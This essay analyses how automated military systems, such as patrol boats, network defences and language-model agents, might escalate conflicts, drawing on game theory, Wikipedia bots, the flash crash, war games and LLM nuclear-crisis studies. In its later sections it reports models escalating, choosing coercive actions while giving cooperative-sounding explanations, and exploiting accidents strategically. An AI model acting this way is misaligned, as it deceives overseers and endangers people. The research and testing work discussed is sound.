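How much generosity is enough depends on the false-alarm rate:

| Chance of letting an apparent attack pass (g) | Share of rounds spent attacking if e is 0.1% | Share if e is 5% |
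|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 98% |
| 1% | 9% | 83% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 31% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 5% |

The share of rounds spent attacking stays low only if g is many times larger than e, so a g set from trials in good weather can be too small in a storm. If a storm raises the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 5%, boats that rarely attacked all summer will attack in almost a third of rounds.

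Generosity reduces the punishment that a deliberate attacker should expect by only a tenth, because the boat still replies nine times out of ten. The boat should choose at random which attacks to let pass, because if it ignored every tenth one, a rival could learn the pattern and save its worst act for that turn.

### What game theory adds

Game theorists found this weakness decades ago in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the game, and the strategy that attracted the most attention was tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. In those tournaments, players never made a move by mistake or misread the other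 player's move.

*The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that tit for tat does drastically worse when there are errors, however rare. Adding some unconditional generosity fixes this without letting the other player exploit it. *Another side of Tit For Tat* (Glynatsi, 2017) checked Molander's claim by simulation. When random errors flipped some of their moves, two tit-for-tat players scored no better on average than if one of them had chosen its moves by tossing a coin.

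Those errors also turn some defections into cooperation. The equivalent for the boats is a sensor that also misses real attacks. If the sensor raises a false alarm with probability e and misses an attack with probability m, then under strict reply in kind the share of turns on which each boat attacks settles at e/(e + m). Equal rates of false alarms and misses therefore give 50%, whether each rate is one in ten or one in a million. Lower rates only make the boats take longer to reach that level.

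Buying sensors that miss fewer attacks can lead to more attacks, because a missed attack goes unanswered, just as if the state had chosen to forgive it. Suppose both states' sensors miss attacks and raise false alarms at equal rates. If both states then switch to sensors that miss a tenth as many attacks but raise just as many false alarms, the share of rounds spent attacking rises from 50% to 91%.

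*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared remedies using tournaments, simulations and theory. Generous tit for tat did very well against players that had not adapted to errors, but a contrite version was better against those that had. A contrite player that defects by mistake accepts the retaliation and doesn't answer it, so the exchange ends after one defection each. But Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a choice, which a player can notice. A boat whose sensors misread a quiet round doesn't know it has made a mistake. Contrition would probably need a second check after the event, such as comparing the recordings of all four boats.

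Some of the evidence comes from *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, in which Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had human volunteers play the game with errors added. Where the payoffs could sustain cooperation, the successful strategies did not retaliate for a first defection.

The boats could copy this by waiting for two apparent attacks in a row. The first mistaken reply would then come after nearly six days on average instead of eight minutes, and it would usually go unanswered, because the rival would also be waiting for a second attack. The six-day figure assumes that false alarms are independent, but they often won't be, because a fault or stray signal that causes a false alarm in one second will probably still be there in the next.

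### When each reply is harsher than the last

The attacks so far have all been equally severe. If each reply is instead 1.2 times as severe as the act it answers, severity reaches 95 times the starting level after 25 replies and 114 times after 26. Passing 100 times the starting level therefore takes 26 seconds at one reply a second, but four hours and twenty minutes at one reply every ten minutes, which is long enough to contact a minister, even at night.

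When the two sides have different multipliers, an exchange shrinks if the product of the multipliers is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. For example, if State A's replies are 1.5 times as severe as the acts they answer and State B's are 0.6 times as severe, the product is 0.9. If State B starts with an act of severity 10, State A replies at 15, State B at 9, State A at 13.5 and State B at 8.1, and the exchange eventually dies out.

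Safety depends on both rules together, so neither state can establish it by inspecting only its own. If State B's next software update raises its multiplier from 0.6 to 0.7, the product becomes 1.05 and severity doubles about every fourteen pairs of replies, even though each of State B's replies is still milder than the attack it answers. State A's rule is unchanged, and State A may not know that State B's has changed. Alone, State A can at most set its multiplier low enough to be safe against the highest one it thinks State B might plausibly have. If that is 1.5, State A must keep its own below about 0.67.

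Two booksellers' pricing programs produced a runaway of this type on Amazon in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen found two new copies of an out-of-print book about flies on sale, the cheaper one at $1,730,045.91. Eisen recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that used copies started at $35.54. According to The Register (2011), he worked out that once a day one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other then set its own at 1.270589 times the first seller's.

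The product is about 1.268, so prices rose by almost 27% a day. At that rate, a price takes about eight weeks to go from $35 to the peak of nearly $23.7 million. The first seller's program only undercut its competitor, and anyone who tested it alone would have called it harmless. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), the increases ended when one of the sellers noticed. The sellers had hours between price changes to intervene, so a slow exchange is only safer if somebody is watching it.

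A response rule can also have a multiplier above 1 that nobody wrote into it. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues had six pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's fingers. Their task was to match the force they had felt, but they escalated. Both sides reported honestly what they felt, and the escalation came from the way the brain processes force. Software may have a similar bias. State A can measure the damage to its own boat precisely but can only guess at the damage it does in return. If its guesses are too low, a rule that orders an equal reply will produce a larger one.

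Generosity helps less here than it did with false alarms. If the error rate stays the same, each side has a one-in-ten chance of letting an attack pass, and each reply is 1.2 times as severe as the last, about 6% of mistaken exchanges would still last 26 replies. By then they would be more than a hundred times as severe as when they started. For two boats acting once a second, this would happen roughly every two and a half hours unless something capped the severity. The boats would be peaceful more than 99% of the time, so a manager who looked only at that average would miss the danger.

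### Wikipedia's editing bots

Wikipedia has a large record of automated programs undoing one another's work. Volunteers run these bots to fix links, remove vandalism and update notices. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) counted reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of a page, in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On the English edition, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over the decade, while each human editor reverted other humans an average of 3 times. A bot typically took about a month to revert another bot back, and some of these apparent fights went on for years.

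The higher count mostly reflects how much bots edit. Tsvetkova and colleagues themselves found that reverts were a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. A more serious problem is that a revert may not be hostile. In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the study on newer data and examined what the bots were doing. When an editor renames an article, bots redirect the old links to the new title. If another editor later restores the old name, a second bot changes the links back. The database then shows one bot undoing another's work, though both did what their owners wanted.

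Of 561,936 reverts between bots on Wikipedia in seven languages, 93.9% were not reverted in turn. Geiger and Halfaker estimate that no more than 4% of the reverts were genuine conflict, and their best estimate is about 0.5%. Both had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, so they knew the bots' purposes well but weren't complete outsiders. They also relied heavily on the notes that bots attach to their edits to classify the reverts, although they checked samples against the edits themselves. The 93.9% figure doesn't depend on those notes, however, and it is hard to reconcile with widespread fighting.

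Anyone who monitors the cable patrols could make the same mistake as the first count, because a log of every time a boat gets in a rival's way will fill up with routine traffic. Geiger and Halfaker reached their lower estimate by looking for pairs of bots that had reverted each other repeatedly on one page, with less than 180 days between edit and revert, and then removing the known kinds of routine work. For the boats, the number to watch is how often one response triggers another.

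The few real fights match the false-alarm model closely. In July 2016 one bot was adding archive links to dead references, but a bug made it delete part of each reference instead. A second bot repaired the damage, and the two reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on one page. The faulty bot labeled these edits as source rescues throughout. Another pair fought because an administrator had given one bot new instructions about a category name but forgotten to update the page that governed the other. In both cases the bots' developers agreed about what should happen, and a person ended the fight soon after noticing it.

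None of these fights became more severe, however long they lasted, because a revert can only undo an edit, which makes the multiplier 1. Wikipedia is therefore good evidence that simple rules can keep triggering each other, but it reveals little about escalation. It is also a much safer setting than a disputed sea, where no one has authority over State A and State B. On Wikipedia, a committee approves each bot in advance, and any administrator can block one that misbehaves.

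### The flash crash of 2010

Writers on military AI more often use an example from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, treats the crash as a warning of what interacting military systems might do. It describes high-frequency trading algorithms, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, as the primary drivers of the crash.

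*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report on the crash. According to that report, the crash began when one large investor decided to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The investor's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. When other traders traded more, the program sold more, even if they were only passing its own contracts around.

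Kirilenko and colleagues, who had data on every account in that market, found that the fastest traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell. Together with slower middlemen, these traders never held more than a net 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale. In an earlier version of their paper, they wrote that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

The crash is thus a weak example of two response rules escalating each other from nothing, and a better example of a rule that did not account for its own effects. A network defence would have the same fault if it answered every rise in hostile traffic with more probing and counted the replies to those probes as hostile traffic.

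The fall ended after an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The pause began at 2:45:28 p.m., with less than 1% of the morning's buy orders left. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders, but no sale could go through. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise. Five seconds is too short for people to confer, so the pause must have worked mainly by letting orders collect before sales resumed.

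The pause worked only in the market it covered, and selling continued in individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. Regulators then extended the idea to individual shares. CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes new rules that halt a share for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes. By analogy, a pause that covers only the boats at the cable would not stop the two network defences.

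### Does speed make a flash war likely?

The best-known version of the flash war argument comes from Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argues that if one side's machines react faster, its rival has to speed up too, even if the faster decisions are worse. People then become too slow to take part. Each side may have tested its own system thoroughly, but neither can test it against the enemy's, so nobody knows how the two will interact. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Scharre also wrote that regulators can halt trading in a crashing share, but there is no similar safeguard on the battlefield.

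Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that the need to fight at machine speed and people's habit of deferring to automated advice could both make unintended escalation more likely. They also note that there is no known case of an accidental war. Security experts interviewed for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, warned that AI would shorten the time for decisions, though none felt confident predicting the outcome. These warnings are informed opinion and not evidence that a flash war has nearly happened.

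The strongest reply is that machines do decide quickly, but this usually doesn't matter because an exchange moves only as fast as its slowest step. If a missile needs twenty minutes to arrive, a defender who decides in a millisecond gains almost nothing over one who takes a minute, and loses the chance to check. Scharre's own example of good human judgement fits this reply. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the new system and thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and reported a malfunction. He had time to check because real missiles would still have been on their way.

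On this view, flash wars are a danger only where the speed of decisions determines the speed of the conflict, as in jamming, network attacks and fights at very close range. In the cable case, some contests are limited by decision speed and others by how fast the boats can move. A boat travelling at 20 knots needs about 100 seconds to cover a kilometre. If every reply means crossing that distance to block a rival, 26 replies take 43 minutes, and a rule that made the boat wait 30 seconds for the duty officer would put it at little disadvantage. Jamming takes effect at once, so during the same 30-second wait a boat would be without its position fix or its orders. A network defence can also respond within a second if it already has access to the rival's computers, but otherwise it may need much longer.

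However, the officer has less time to respond as the boats get closer. If one boat closes on the other at ten metres a second, they will collide in five seconds from 50 metres apart, or twenty seconds from 200 metres. A state that wants people to stay in charge might therefore gain more from requiring boats to keep a minimum distance apart than from installing a faster display in the control room.

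The reply about speed also doesn't rule out a fast exchange setting off a slow one. Suppose the two network defences break into each other's systems for half a minute and State B loses contact with its boats. Nothing has moved on the water yet, but State B may take the silence as preparation for a seizure and send more boats. It would then have decided badly despite having plenty of time, because its understanding of events came from an exchange too fast for anyone to follow. Scharre's argument is therefore convincing for networks and jamming, but for boats mainly at close quarters or after the networks have failed.

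### What the models leave out

Both models treat errors as random, but a rival can cause them deliberately. If State B learns that State A's boats always answer jamming with jamming, it can feed the boats a false signal and film their response as proof of State A's aggression. Generosity gives some protection because the trick then sometimes fails. But a state that fears such tricks should assume a much higher false-alarm rate than its own trials produced.

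A single scale of severity is another simplification. If jamming a boat's video also cuts its steering link, State B may rate the act at 1 and State A at 10. A reply that State A regards as milder than the offence will then look to State B like a large escalation. Both states could wrongly calculate a product below 1. Before trusting the calculation, State A's planners should rate each act on the list twice, as its sender and as its target, and use the higher figure as the severity the rival will perceive.

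The severity of real acts also has a ceiling. At one reply a second and a multiplier of 1.2, two minutes of exchange would multiply severity by about three billion, but boats that carry a jammer and a grapple can't do that much harm. In practice they would reach the worst thing they can do and repeat it. The conflict could then escalate further only by spreading, for instance to the shore computers or to crewed ships, and people may still control that step. It therefore matters a good deal whether the response rule lets a boat call for help from anything more dangerous than itself.

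The hardest gap to fill is that the models don't cover systems without a fixed response rule. They suit a program that responds to the same signal in the same way each time. An autonomous cyber agent built on a general AI model may weigh the history of an exchange, guess at the rival's purpose and change its approach halfway through. It might notice a false alarm that a simple rule would respond to, or it might decide that striking hard early will end the conflict. Its multiplier isn't written in its code, so its owner can only estimate it by running the agent many times against different opponents, in war games or simulations, and recording how hard it hits back.

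## Testing the prediction in war games and simulations

Researchers have used several methods to test how such clashes might unfold. Tabletop exercises with officers show how people might respond to a clash between machines, but the machines are imaginary. Other tests have real programs attack each other on a closed network, without any government reacting. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can simulate governments thousands of times, though researchers have mostly asked them about nuclear war. No public test has set the automated systems of two rival states against each other.

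The number of runs also limits what a test can show. A war game with people needs a room full of officers for hours, so researchers rarely repeat one more than a few times. A few runs may be enough to find one way a crisis could escalate, but not to estimate how often it would escalate that way.

### RAND's game of automated militaries

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight co-authors at the American research organisation RAND, describes a war game set in a future East Asia. China faces the United States, Japan and South Korea, and all four have large numbers of AI and autonomous systems. The Japan-based Sasakawa Peace Foundation published a move-by-move account of the game later that year.

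China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack to disconnect a Chinese aircraft carrier from the central AI system that advised China's forces, but this had little effect because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on the system. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the disputed Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched, then blockaded one Japanese port with one destroyer, as its AI directed. The American players saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.

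China then turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their autonomous aircraft. Although nobody had died, Japan and the United States decided that China had gone too far and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China fired missiles at their fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. When the game ended, the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

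RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. But in the Sasakawa account, no move depends on a fast reaction. According to that account, the conflict escalated because the American players failed to understand the one-ship blockade and China apparently believed that attacking uncrewed targets carried little risk. The side that relied more on human decisions also caused the first deaths. The game is therefore better evidence that misreading an opponent leads to escalation than that speed does.

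In its report, RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. This forecast is plausible, but the game didn't test it, and the report's summary lists it among the implications for deterrence rather than the insights from the game. The report is still often read as showing that machines are bad at recognising de-escalation. Players in the game did use the autonomy settings themselves to signal resolve.

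This was one game, and different players might have ended it at the first blockade. But the conflict escalated beyond the low level when one side attacked a target with people in it, much as the clash over the T-4 air base did.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Controlled comparisons are rarer. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to the same crisis. The fictional country of Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, an American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

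None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three that lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the chance of this split would be 1 in 35, or about 3%. The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, although the sample is tiny.

The players' discussions help explain the difference. Those who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill, and most thought an airstrike would lead to escalation they didn't want. Those who had lost a crew talked about reputation, preventing another attack and recovering the bodies, which two teams planned to do by sending forces into Katunia.

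Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. Deaths therefore can't fully explain the difference. Officers seem to treat an attack on a crewed aircraft as a different kind of act.

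The teams planned only one move, and Katunia never replied, so the game didn't show where the milder plans would have led. Some of those plans were risky. One drone team wanted fighter jets to escort later drones and threatened to use force after another attack. If a second drone had been shot down, the team would have had pilots nearby and a threat to carry out. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if drone losses mount, which is roughly what happened in RAND's game.

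A separate war game supports the other half of his argument, that drones make clashes more frequent. Players were more willing to shoot at a rival's drones if they expected a mild response. He writes in *The Remote Revolution*, as quoted by Space Daily, that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". A government that once had to choose between protesting and attacking people can now attack a machine instead.

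In these experiments, people flew the drones by remote control and people chose the response. The players showed restraint because they learned that nobody had died and relaxed. Lin-Greenberg's finding therefore applies at the cable only if an officer chooses the reply or someone has written similar restraint into the response rule.

### Programs that attack and defend

In August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven teams entered machines that played without human help on a closed network. Each machine received the same unfamiliar programs. It had to keep them running while it looked for flaws, patched its own copies and attacked its rivals' copies. The machines did all of this, and Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, won.

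In this contest, installing a patch took a program offline for a round and could make it slower afterwards, so a machine might do better to leave a known flaw unpatched. A machine lost no points for attacking a rival. The contest showed that machines could find, fix and exploit flaws unaided, but it couldn't show whether they would hold back from attacking, because the scoring gave them no reason to.

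Later contests have used AI agents built on language models. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports 23 matches between teams of these agents, which scored by stealing files from the other side and keeping their own services running. The most common result was a draw in which neither side stole a file and all services stayed online. Across the 46 team entries, agents broke into a rival machine 13 times and patched a flaw 25 times. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports 20-minute matches covering ten machines each. The two sides tied on four machines in one match and five in another.

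These draws look stable because the agents' attempts to break in failed. If State A's and State B's network defences had probed each other this way, both duty officers would have seen a quiet night. The quiet would last only until one side installed a better model, and the agents in these contests are already more than a year old. Tests of network defences should therefore count attempted attacks as well as successful ones.

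### Language models in charge of states

The study that started most of this work, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. In it, eight copies of one model each ran a country for 14 simulated days. Every day the copies picked from 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in simulations that started from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, and nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human feedback, escalated the most.

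*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar results for 12 later models.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the rival's next move. Each then publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. They chose from 30 options described in words, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

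At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available. After an action at the nuclear level, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Payne also built in accidents, which resemble the false alarms at the cable. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a harsher one and told only that model. This happened in 86% of the games. The rivals couldn't distinguish the accidents from deliberate attacks, and some of the models tried to exploit the confusion. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its rival now thought it more reckless than it was, and decided to use that reputation to secure its gains.

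A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found less escalation. It put single multiple-choice questions to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. No model chose nuclear use more than 2% of the time.

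GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, so the gap can't come only from the choice of models. Part of it arises because each game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them in about 28% of such games. But GPT-5.2 used them in 64% of its games. The rest of the gap presumably comes from pressures that build up over a game, such as lost territory, broken promises and an approaching deadline. A model's answer to an isolated question is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave late in a long exchange.

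The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24% of these questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An inspector who saw such a system hold back in a single test would therefore learn very little about whether it would do so again.

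### How much the prompt and the rules matter

Small changes to a game can greatly change its escalation rate. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peacetime version of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small open model, Mistral-7B. Adding fewer than 50 words that told the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate cut the average escalation score by 57%. Reducing the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, cut the score by 48%. Giving the model a summary of research on escalation was much less effective, cutting the score by 8%.

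Elbaum and Panter's evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. They tested one model ten times under each condition, and escalation still rose over the 14 days, though by about 40% less. They also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so they can't tell good judgement from giving in.

Prompt wording can also increase escalation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a game about sovereignty over Greenland in which models escalated in 10.7% of cases at baseline and in 28.6% when the prompt primed them for coercion. Some models gave cooperative or legal-sounding reasons while they chose coercive actions, so a manager who reviewed only those explanations would have missed the coercion.

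The language a model reasons in may also affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models one final decision in a contest over a resource. Only the model's own side had nuclear weapons, and nobody could retaliate. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English.

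The rules of the game have at least as much influence as the wording. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) covers 320 games between copies of four models. War broke out in 65% of the basic games, 81% of the games with more players, and every game in which the players knew there would be exactly ten rounds. Letting the players communicate reduced the rate to 42.5%. Payne found a similar deadline effect in GPT-5.2, but his games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the effect.

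| Study | What changed | Result without the change | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbaum and Panter | A prompt to consider de-escalation | Average escalation score of 6.4 | 2.8 |
| *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* | A prompt that primed coercion | Escalation in 10.7% of cases | 28.6% |
| *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* | A known final round | War in 65% of games | 100% |
| *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* | Communication between players | War in 65% of games | 42.5% |
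| Payne | A deadline, for GPT-5.2 | Median peak of 175 on a scale to 1,000 | 900 |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advising North Korea instead of the United States | Nuclear threat or use in 10% of answers | 31% |

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that much of the escalation in these studies comes from how the games are set up. The two analysts, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers played by AI. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. They found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, it used the weapons.

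They ran each version only a few times and say that they can't separate the effect of the goal from that of free-form moves. But their suspicion fits the rest of the evidence better than the idea that language models are simply aggressive. Payne's games always produced a winner, and his models had territory to lose. For State A, the sentence defining an agent's mission therefore deserves as much testing as the agent. The same software may behave quite differently if its mission is to "keep State B away from the cable" rather than to "keep the cable working".

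### Objections to the games

People in a war game know that nobody will die. Lin-Greenberg accepts that low stakes and short timescales may make players more willing to take risks, and League and Dawson add that games encourage players to act when real officials might wait. These problems undermine any estimate of how often real crises would escalate. They affect Lin-Greenberg's comparison less, because the teams that lost a drone and the teams they were compared with were all playing a game.

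Models may also repeat patterns from their training data instead of responding to events in the game. This seems to have happened in a set of Napoleonic war games that League and Dawson ran, in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened before then. A model trained on decades of writing about nuclear strategy may do something similar in a simulated nuclear crisis. If so, its behavior there would be a bad guide to a dispute between patrol boats, which people have written much less about.

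Text games also differ from deployed systems. A patrol boat's control software works from radar tracks, not written accounts of concerns such as national prestige. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model set up with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the ones they tested. The results therefore apply most directly to AI that advises the duty officer, and fairly well to cyber agents built on the same kinds of model. They provide little evidence about a boat with a fixed response rule.

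The biggest gap in these studies is that few stay below the threshold of war. On Payne's scale, nuclear signalling starts at 125 out of 1,000, so everything that could happen at the cable would fit into the bottom eighth. The menus of actions also leave out the moves that matter most in low-level conflict. Jensen and colleagues' menu had no option to ask for more information or send a private message. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

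One tabletop game came close to the cable case. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Hoover Institution asked experts to consider American and Chinese uncrewed vessels and drones meeting in the Pacific. According to Breaking Defense (2024), the experts wanted the United States to lead in setting rules for avoiding collisions. CNAS (2024) develops such rules in a related report, but a discussion among experts can't show how often the machines would escalate.

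### A test plan for the cable

State A can't borrow State B's software, so it has to build stand-ins and run them against its own boats and network defence in simulation. For the boats, it could test strict reply in kind, a generous version that lets some apparent attacks pass, a rule that waits for two apparent attacks in a row, and one that only withdraws and reports. Strict reply in kind should fail, but it belongs in the test because a simulator in which it looks safe is faulty. For the network defence, State A could compare a program that only isolates intruders with one that is also allowed to break into their computers.

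Each candidate should meet at least these opponents:

- an exact copy of itself, since both states may buy similar software or arrive at the same idea
- a boat that always replies in kind
- a boat whose replies are 1.5 times as severe as the acts they answer
- a deceiver that plants false signals and saves its worst act for when the satellite link is down
- a broken boat that drifts towards the cable and answers nobody
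- an AI agent, told in some runs only to protect its own boats and in others to win control of the cable by Friday.

The simulations should include calm weather and storms, working and broken links, and boats that start 50 or 500 metres apart. They need to run the boats and the network defence together, because testing either alone would miss cases where a network fault causes a clash on the water.

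The most informative measurement is the total severity of the replies that a hostile act directly triggers, divided by the severity of the act itself. Testers calculate this for every hostile act and take the average. If the average is below 1, exchanges tend to shrink. Suppose two boats each leave one apparent attack in ten unanswered and reply to the rest 1.2 times as hard. The expected severity grows even though each act triggers only 0.9 replies on average, because 0.9 times 1.2 is 1.08. With that multiplier, the boats would have to leave more than one attack in six unanswered to bring the average below 1.

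Testers should also record the worst act in each run, whether the exchange spread between the water and the network, and how long the officer had to stop it. They also need to check whether the boats still protected the cable, because a boat that never responds would pass every test of escalation but be useless for protection.

State A should write down the results that would stop deployment before it runs anything, or its officials will be tempted to explain away a bad one. Reasonable grounds would be:

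- an average severity passed on of 1 or more, against any opponent in any weather
- a single run in which a machine seizes, rams or breaks into something without the order it is supposed to need
- exchanges that regularly reach serious damage before an officer could have cancelled them
- an AI agent that chooses a serious act in some runs and restraint in others when nothing in the situation has changed.

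The number of clean runs needed, meaning simulated encounters without a serious escalation, depends on how often the boats meet. Suppose they have ten encounters a day, or 3,650 a year, and State A will accept a 1% yearly chance of a serious escalation that nobody ordered. To be 95% confident that the risk is no higher, it needs about 1.1 million clean runs. That is feasible for a fixed rule, which a computer can run very quickly, but an AI agent is slower and more expensive. A thousand clean runs would still be compatible with a 0.3% chance per encounter, or about eleven serious escalations a year. Unless State A can do far more runs, testing alone can't justify letting the agent choose serious acts.

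All these figures depend on how well the simulator copies the sea and the rival. The next stage should therefore use real boats in State A's own waters, with some of them playing State B. Duty officers should work normal shifts, including nights, without knowing when the staged attacks will come. This partly answers the objection that players know they are in a game. State A would have to repeat the tests after every change to the software or the agent's instructions. It should also keep comparing State B's real behaviour with that of the stand-ins, and suspend automatic replies if State B's boats do something that none of the stand-ins did.

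## Deciding what a machine may do without asking

Even after running simulations, someone in State A still has to write down what its machines may do without asking. Delegation is permission, given in advance, for a machine to take a class of actions without asking. One setting for a whole machine is too crude, because a boat that steers itself well may be bad at deciding when to tow a rival away. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) describes how the Defense Science Board came to treat autonomy as a division of tasks between a person and a computer, which can change during a mission. On that view, the owner has to decide separately whether to delegate each class of actions.

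### A ladder of actions

The possible actions can be ranked from those that hardly affect the rival to those that take place inside its own network or territory. The ranking is rough, because a careless manoeuvre can do more harm than a brief burst of jamming.

Observation is the easiest action to delegate, because a machine can watch a dozen radar tracks all night, which a person can't do. The main risk is that the rival misreads how the machine watches, for instance if a boat moves in very close to get footage.

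A late warning does little good, so a machine should be able to send one without waiting for approval. But a warning that threatens a consequence commits the government to carrying it out, and crews will learn to ignore a boat that warns every passing trawler. Limiting the machine to a fixed message that states a fact, such as the position of a nearby undersea cable, reduces both problems.

Manoeuvring is harder to delegate, because a boat five seconds from a collision has to steer itself, but the same freedom would let it ram another vessel. In one of Leys's hypothetical scenarios, a Chinese drone harasses an American fighter and its four autonomous escorts over disputed islands. One escort's software classifies the pilot as in danger. The drone is too close for the escort to fire, so the escort flies into it. Each government accuses the other of recklessness and sends more uncrewed patrols.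 An owner can reduce this risk by letting a machine move away from a rival without asking but requiring approval for it to move closer.

An owner can safely let a jammed boat change frequency or go home without asking, but letting it jam in return is riskier. Jamming takes effect at once and does no lasting damage in itself, and a boat that has lost its link can't ask for permission to jam. But a storm can also cut the link, so the boat might retaliate when no one has jammed it. In the simplest model of false alarms, two sides that always replied in kind never stopped retaliating. Jamming also affects fishing boats, and it may cut the link that the rival's officer would use to call a boat back.

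Blocking connections inside one's own network is the active measure best suited to delegation. Malicious software can spread within seconds, alarms may arrive by the thousand, and the owner can usually restore a connection that the defence cut by mistake. The law is also simple, because the computers belong to the owner. The danger is that an attacker fakes an intrusion to make the defence cut off something important. The owner can limit this risk by listing connections the program may never cut, starting with the duty officer's link to the boats.

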